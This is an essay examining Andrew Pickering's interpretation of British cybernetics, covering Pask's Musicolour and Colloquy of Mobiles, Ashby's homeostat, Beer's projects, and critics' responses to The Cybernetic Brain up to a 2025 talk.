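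In the Colloquy of Mobiles, Pask let machines play the game with one another. He showed it in 1968 at *Cybernetic Serendipity*, an exhibition at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. Five robots hung from the ceiling, two of which he called male and three female. *Exhibitionary Feedback. On Cybernetic Serendipity*, an essay on the exhibition, quotes his description. Each male had two "drives", O and P, which Pask associated with orange and puce light. The drives built up over time, and the male's main goal was to reduce them.

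To do that, a male needed a female's help. It flashed a light, and a female that was "willing to co-operate" answered with a sound in time with the flashes. The website of a later replica, Colloquy of Mobiles, describes what happened next. The male's light became steady, and the female stopped moving its mirror up and down when the mirror reflected the beam onto a receptor on the male. This satisfied the male's drive, and it made a sound to end the encounter. The female lowered its own drive by one point and stored the mirror's angle in short-term memory. Then they both turned away. If the light missed the receptor, or somebody got in the way, the encounter soon ended without satisfaction.

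*Gordon Pask* (2008), a blog post about the work, says that visitors interfered with the robots using flashlights and mirrors, which let them imitate a male's signal or reflect its beam as a female would. For Pask this was "the really interesting issue". The robots could not interpret the patterns of light and sound they made, but people could, and he supposed that visitors would try to produce patterns they found pleasing, though he added, "I do not know." He wrote this as a plan some months before the exhibition, so it is evidence only of what he hoped visitors would do. Even establishing how the robots worked took some reconstruction, and Pangaro and McLeish (2018), who were planning the full-size replica, began by collecting whatever material survived.

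The argument about Cybersyn has a counterpart in the art world. *Exhibitionary Feedback* contrasts Pickering's hopeful view of Pask with a darker one that draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought modern power works less by shutting people in than by continually adjusting what surrounds them. Musicolour adjusted its surroundings in a sense, since its fading lights pushed the performer to play differently. But a performer who disliked this could stop playing, while a nationalised factory could not so easily leave Cybersyn.

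### Rest and novelty

Musicolour looks more like the homeostat's opposite, although Pickering said in 2010 that all of Pask's devices adapted "on the model of the homeostat". Ashby's machine changed its settings in response to a disturbance, whereas Musicolour changed in response to sameness.

A single account can be saved by picking a different key variable, though almost any behaviour will fit if one can choose the variable afterwards. If the variable is the amount of novelty in the music, Musicolour and its performer together are ultrastable. When novelty falls too low, the machine alters its response, and the performer's next idea brings the novelty back up. But this description hides an important difference. The homeostat's search ends when it succeeds, while Musicolour's lasts as long as the performance because every success soon becomes repetition. The Colloquy is somewhere in between,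 because its robots seek satisfaction but their drives build up again.

Because of this difference, Pickering's 2022 description of the homeostat suits Musicolour much better. He contrasted the thermostat, which suppresses variation, with the homeostat, which he said "experimented productively" with the world. But the homeostat also suppresses variation, and it experiments only to do so.

Dubberly and Pangaro distinguish steering towards a goal from discovering what the goal should be. The homeostat can only steer. A musician playing with Musicolour may discover an effect worth pursuing that nobody had planned, which is closer to the mangle. But only the musician's goals change. Pask chose to make Musicolour respond less to repetition, just as Ashby chose the homeostat's 45-degree limit. Beer's organisations could also revise their goals in principle, because they included people, although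 in Chile the government had already decided that the goal was to raise production.

One account of adaptation covers the work of Ashby, Beer and Pask if it is limited to method. In each case the parts act, respond to the results and change, without first obtaining a complete description of one another. The account doesn't cover whether the parts should seek stability or disrupt it, and the answer differs for a steel mill and a musician.

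## What did the later book change, and how did readers respond?

In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering (2010) expanded the argument of his 25-page article into a book of more than 500 pages. He kept the homeostat as his model and still connected it to the mangle, but he covered three more people and added a political aim. He subtitled the book *Sketches of Another Future* because he now saw the cyberneticians' projects as possible models for doing things differently.

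The later book adds the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, and Grey Walter, a brain researcher who built robot tortoises. With them, Pickering could argue that British cybernetics was a science of the brain that grew out of psychiatry. *Cybernetics in Action*, a long review of the book, contrasts this with the standard story, in which the field came from American mathematics and engineering.

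The book also relies on the term "ontological theatre", for a machine or project that acts out a view of the world. An orrery acts out a predictable world. A group of connected homeostats acts out one in which each part has to discover by trial what the others will do. The term changes what counts as a success. Beer's pond can be good theatre even though it never managed a factory, and so can the Fun Palace, a building that Pask worked on with the theatre producer Joan Littlewood in the early 1960s. Its designers wanted it to change shape as people found uses for it, and Pask planned a control system that would get "bored", as Musicolour did. Nobody built it, so we can learn very little from it about how a building and its users would adapt to each other.

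Pickering presents these projects as an alternative to what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called enframing, which means imposing plans made in advance on materials and on other people. Heidegger's contrasting term, revealing, means staying open to what the world turns out to offer. In his 2010 talk, Pickering blamed enframing for disasters such as the destruction of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina. He does not expect anyone to give up enframing entirely, but he thinks a visible alternative would make it seem less natural.

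The later book also gives a good deal of space to spirituality. Beer spent half of each year in a stone cottage in Wales, where he taught tantric yoga. He extended the repeating structure of his Viable System Model down to the consciousness of single cells and up to the cosmos. Pickering enjoys how Beer mixed the worldly and the spiritual, though he says most academics "grit their teeth" when he mentions it.

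### Who adapts to whom

The book's political argument starts from the ways the homeostat could be set up. Ashby could fix the settings of one unit, so that the other units had to do all the adapting. Pickering calls this arrangement asymmetric, and calls an arrangement in which every unit is free to change symmetric.

The difference matters even for the machine alone. If two units are connected and one is locked, the other has 25 settings to try, and it will keep stepping forever if none of them is stable. If both units can change, there are up to 625 combinations, and one of those may be stable.

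Ashby worked in psychiatric research until 1960 and saw treatment as one-sided. On Pickering's account, the doctor had to stand firm while the patient went through one upheaval after another and ended up in something like a normal state. In November 1958 Ashby imagined what he called Blitz therapy, in which the patient would take LSD, be hypnotized while on the drug, and then receive electroshock while hypnotized. Ashby saw war as one-sided too, but he saw social planning as mutual, with the planners and the people they planned for adjusting to one another.

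Bateson applied the mutual version to madness. In 1956 he and three colleagues suggested that schizophrenia was associated with "double binds", impasses between people in which one faces contradictory demands and cannot respond correctly to any of them. Pickering describes a double bind as two homeostats that have settled into a harmful pattern. Bateson also thought psychosis might be an "inner voyage" through which a person could escape the impasse, and that suppressing it might therefore be a mistake.

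Laing and his colleagues tried this out at Kingsley Hall, a large house in London where psychiatrists and patients lived together in the second half of the 1960s. The psychiatrists did not prescribe drugs or electroshock. One therapist, Joe Berke, played animal games of fighting and biting with a resident, Mary Barnes, whose recovery became the house's great success story. Laing expected the psychiatrists to change too, and said the house was a place where the mad could teach the sane to go mad. Kingsley Hall closed in 1970. Similar households followed in north London, but the movement petered out.

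Kingsley Hall shows that people could practise psychiatry this way for several years. But one famous recovery cannot show that it helped patients more than a hospital would have, and Pickering gives no comparison. Mutual adaptation is also not always good for the people involved, since two people in a double bind may be stuck because they are adapting to each other.

Pickering ended the 2010 talk by saying that none of the projects he had discussed was an example of enframing. But Blitz therapy, which he had described earlier in the talk, is a very clear case of imposing a plan on another person. He probably meant only the mutual projects, since those are his sketches of another future. In that case cybernetics does not prevent enframing by itself, because people can still choose a version that isn't mutual, as Ashby, who built the machine, often did.

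### Questions in Aarhus

The fullest discussion of the article itself took place in April 2003, seven years before the book came out, when Nielsen and the seminar audience in Aarhus questioned Pickering. The published transcript does not identify the individual questioners.

Pickering ends the article by saying that theory in STS can become something other than theory. When asked whether there was a mangle-like approach to science studies, he answered, "It's the kind of thing I do." He suggested applying his ideas on a larger scale, as in his unpublished history of how organic chemistry and the synthetic dye industry changed together in the nineteenth century. When a questioner pointed out that this was still writing, and that taking performance seriously might mean working with Beer instead of studying him, Pickering compared himself to Moses, who saw the Promised Land but never got there.

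The questioner then gave two examples of scholars who had got further. In Paris, Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and their colleagues studied science and also tried to apply their own theory by helping to manage research projects. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), historians had invited scientists to help write the history of their fields. Pickering said that the MIT project, if it was the one he knew, had failed to get scientists to contribute and was closing down. He did not respond to the Paris example, which was a pity, because Callon and Latour, unlike the cyberneticians, had started from STS theory, as the article proposes doing.

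"Of course, the accusation is that I'm not practising what I preach," Pickering said. He would have loved to build robots, and joked that he kept being nice to the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks in the hope of an invitation to his laboratory. He also joked about becoming a management consultant and charging IBM for a day's talk about Heidegger. He had no objection in principle to leaving the library, but conceded that he did not know how to move into another field. The article offers examples of people who already worked in other fields.

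Another questioner asked whether writing about performance is still a way of representing it. This objection is weaker, because Pickering had never wanted to abolish representation, and describing an activity in words does not contradict the claim that the activity matters more. Someone else mentioned the philosopher J. L. Austin, who showed that people also do things with words, as when they make a promise. Pickering agreed but disliked the point because he thought it kept scholars inside a "mirror maze of words" when he wanted to remind them of material things. He might have made better use of it, since writing an article that leads some of its readers to build machines is also a way of acting in the world.

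The hardest question was about politics. Pickering had said that if people took seriously a world that is always becoming something new, they would treat one another differently and the world would be better. The invasion of Iraq had begun only weeks earlier, and a questioner replied that the same view could serve as "a means with which to dominate others". Pickering conceded the point immediately. A former student had just sent him a page from the US Department of Defense about "netcentric warfare", in which everyone has information about everything everywhere, and he thought it looked rather like Beer's ideas. "There's nothing magically good about this ontology and its project," he said. He claimed instead that Beer had shown how to put it into practice democratically.

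To explain why Beer's version is better than the Pentagon's, Pickering was inclined to say that "better" is simply what emerges from experiment. His example was the electric guitar. Nobody in 1960 could have imagined the sound of Jimi Hendrix, or predicted from existing standards that it would be fantastic. The example shows that standards can change along the way, but not that people can do without them, because listeners still had to hear Hendrix and decide that they liked the sound. New weapons also emerge from experiment, but the people on the receiving end of a new kind of warfare have no such choice.

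The distinction between one-sided and mutual adaptation gives Pickering a better reply, because he can object that warfare of this kind makes only one side adjust. In the book he goes further and claims that mutual adaptation has "something inherently democratic" about it and "necessarily implies respect for the other". This claim is too strong, because two armies that keep changing their tactics in response to each other are adapting mutually, but their relationship need not involve democracy or respect.

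### The cyberneticians he left out

Most of the praise for Pickering's book was for its history. The publisher quotes a reviewer in *Nature* who called it the first book-length account of the British pioneers, and one in *Science* who found Pickering's cybernetics "a lot more glamorous and fun" than earlier versions. Fred Turner of Stanford University wrote in an endorsement that it was two books in one, a history and "a quietly passionate critique" of modern ways of knowing and being. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so readers can learn little from them about the book's weak points.

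The philosopher Adrian Ivakhiv also found two books in one. In *Ecology-ontology-politics (1)* (2011), he called the history excellent and the argument about ontology less successful. The literary scholar Jonathan Goodwin was more impressed, though still sceptical at the end. In *Is the Network a Brain?*, he reports that the writer Evgeny Morozov called the book "awful" and says that his own reaction was closer to awe.

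The most serious complaint is that Pickering chose the cyberneticians who suited him. Ivakhiv finds the larger story around them missing, including NASA, the US Air Force and a love of technology with nothing earthy or mystical about it. Goodwin reports three charges from a review by the historian of economics Philip Mirowski: that Pickering ignores the computer, that the US Office of Naval Research funded even the anti-establishment Pask for fifteen years, and that Pickering refuses to discuss how closely Beer resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek.

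Pickering has a reasonable answer to the charge about funding. In the book he rejects what he calls the "doctrine of original sin", the idea that a science stays tainted by its origins. Navy money makes Pask less of an outsider, but it doesn't change how Musicolour or the Colloquy of Mobiles worked.

Hayek's absence from the book is a much bigger problem. Goodwin found him in neither the index nor the list of references. Hayek argued that no central planner could ever gather the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy, and he concluded that planners should leave coordination to the market. Beer also started from an economy that nobody could fully know, but he went to Chile to work for a socialist government, while Hayek became a leading opponent of socialism. A chapter on Hayek would have made it very difficult to suggest that a belief in an unknowable world leads towards Pickering's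 politics. Ivakhiv makes the same point in general terms. He doubts that an ontology can ever determine a politics, because it describes how things relate to one another but leaves open who or what should count.

Early cybernetic brain research owed much to behaviourism, a psychology that explains behaviour by conditioning. Goodwin also finds it peculiar that an offshoot of such a psychology inspired a counterculture devoted to freedom.

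*Cybernetics in Action* suggests that Pickering may have left out the computer deliberately, to write the history of stranger machines that lost out to it. The omission is a problem because a computer program is difficult to place in his contrast between representing and performing, since it is a text in a notation that also runs and does things. The review also points out that ideas close to Pickering's have become common in cognitive science, where many researchers now treat thinking as something that a body does in its surroundings. This is encouraging for the ideas, but it weakens the book's case that they are an alternative the mainstream has not taken up.

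Ivakhiv takes this further. He finds roughly the same ontology within modern science, in complexity theory, robotics and perhaps all of ecology, and outside science in free jazz, where the players respond to one another without knowing what will come next. "But that isn't cybernetics; it's just music," he writes. A description that fits Ashby's homeostat, a pond and a jazz quartet equally well may be true of all three, but it does not identify what was special about cybernetics.

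Pickering is open about being selective. In 2010 he said that everyone could have their own history of cybernetics by picking out their favourite bits, and that his talk covered "the strands that speak to me". He also reported Ashby's plans for the mentally ill, which he could easily have left out. His selectiveness does not undermine his descriptions of particular machines, or his modest claim that it is useful to have more ways of doing architecture or psychiatry. But it weakens any claim about cybernetics as a whole, because a pattern in the cases he chose may result from how he chose them.

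### The view from 2025

Pickering conceded more in his talk to the Cybernetics Society at Loughborough in the summer of 2025. He called his search for a common essence in the cyberneticians' writings "a mistake" and said the story in his book was his own invention. He still defended the story, saying that it went deeper than the texts he had derived it from, connected all the projects that fascinated him, and could lead to new ones.

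Pickering left out the projects that did not fit his story, so it is not surprising that the story connects the rest. And if none of the cyberneticians stated the deeper view, it is hard to tell whether they held it. This matters because he had also argued that ontology makes a practical difference. *The Nonmodern Ontological Theatre* (2018), a review in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*, takes the book to mean that the ontology is a necessary part of cybernetic projects. Pickering had made a similar claim about the pond in 2010, when he said he did not think anyone could dream up such a scheme without already seeing the world as made of exceedingly complex systems. That is plausible for Beer, who coined the term, but much less so for Ashby, who set out to show that a brain could be entirely mechanical. Pickering's whole story rests on the homeostat, and if Ashby could build it while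 thinking that, building it does not require Pickering's view of the world.

Pickering also told the Loughborough audience that cybernetics had become a backwater. He complained that its old guard had made fun of him by claiming not to know what "ontology" meant, while an audience at the London Buddhist Centre had been the most sympathetic he had ever met. He took the nearly 7,000 citations of *The Mangle of Practice* as a sign of allies whom cyberneticians were ignoring, though a citation count doesn't show how many of the citing scholars care about cybernetics. He was less confident about politics than in the later book, where he had gone out of his way to answer critics who saw cybernetics as a science of policing. He now wondered whether he should have bothered, because the Society had just opened a series of public events with one about policing the internet.

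That leaves his claim that the story can lead to new projects, which is the easiest to test. His evidence is his latest book, *Acting with the World* (2025), which applies the idea to the environment. Pickering (2025), in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, summarises its main example, the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River. After its completion in 1963, the dam held back sediment that the river used to carry. Sandbanks downstream eroded, and native fish and plants declined. In 1983 an emergency release of water happened to rebuild some of the sandbanks temporarily. The dam's operators later began to stage artificial floods, adjusting each one based on the results of the last. Eventually they timed the floods for when heavy rain had filled two tributaries with extra sediment. The sandbanks still erode between floods, so the operators have to keep staging new ones.

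Pickering calls this a dance of agency and says the operators act just like Ashby's homeostats. Like the homeostat, they act, observe and change, and they got a useful result, which Beer did not with his pond. Unlike the homeostat, which tries its settings blindly, they knew that sandbanks need sediment and could work out when the tributaries would supply it. They also used scientific monitoring and models. Pickering accepts this and treats the models as revisable guides, "better than nothing" in a system whose behaviour nobody can calculate. He says most of his other examples do without science. One is the Japanese farmer Masanobu Fukuoka, who spent several years learning by trial and error how to grow crops without ploughing, weeding or chemicals.

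Pickering describes the operators as finding out "what nature wants to do". This is misleading, because with the dam in place, the river would wear the sandbanks away if the operators didn't intervene. People chose to keep the dam and judged the sandbanks and native fish worth restoring.

At Loughborough, Pickering said that with this book he could "perhaps claim to have practised what I preached". He has taken the idea well beyond the history of cybernetics. But he does not suggest that the dam's operators learned anything from him, and he has again written about other people's experiments, which was the complaint in Aarhus.
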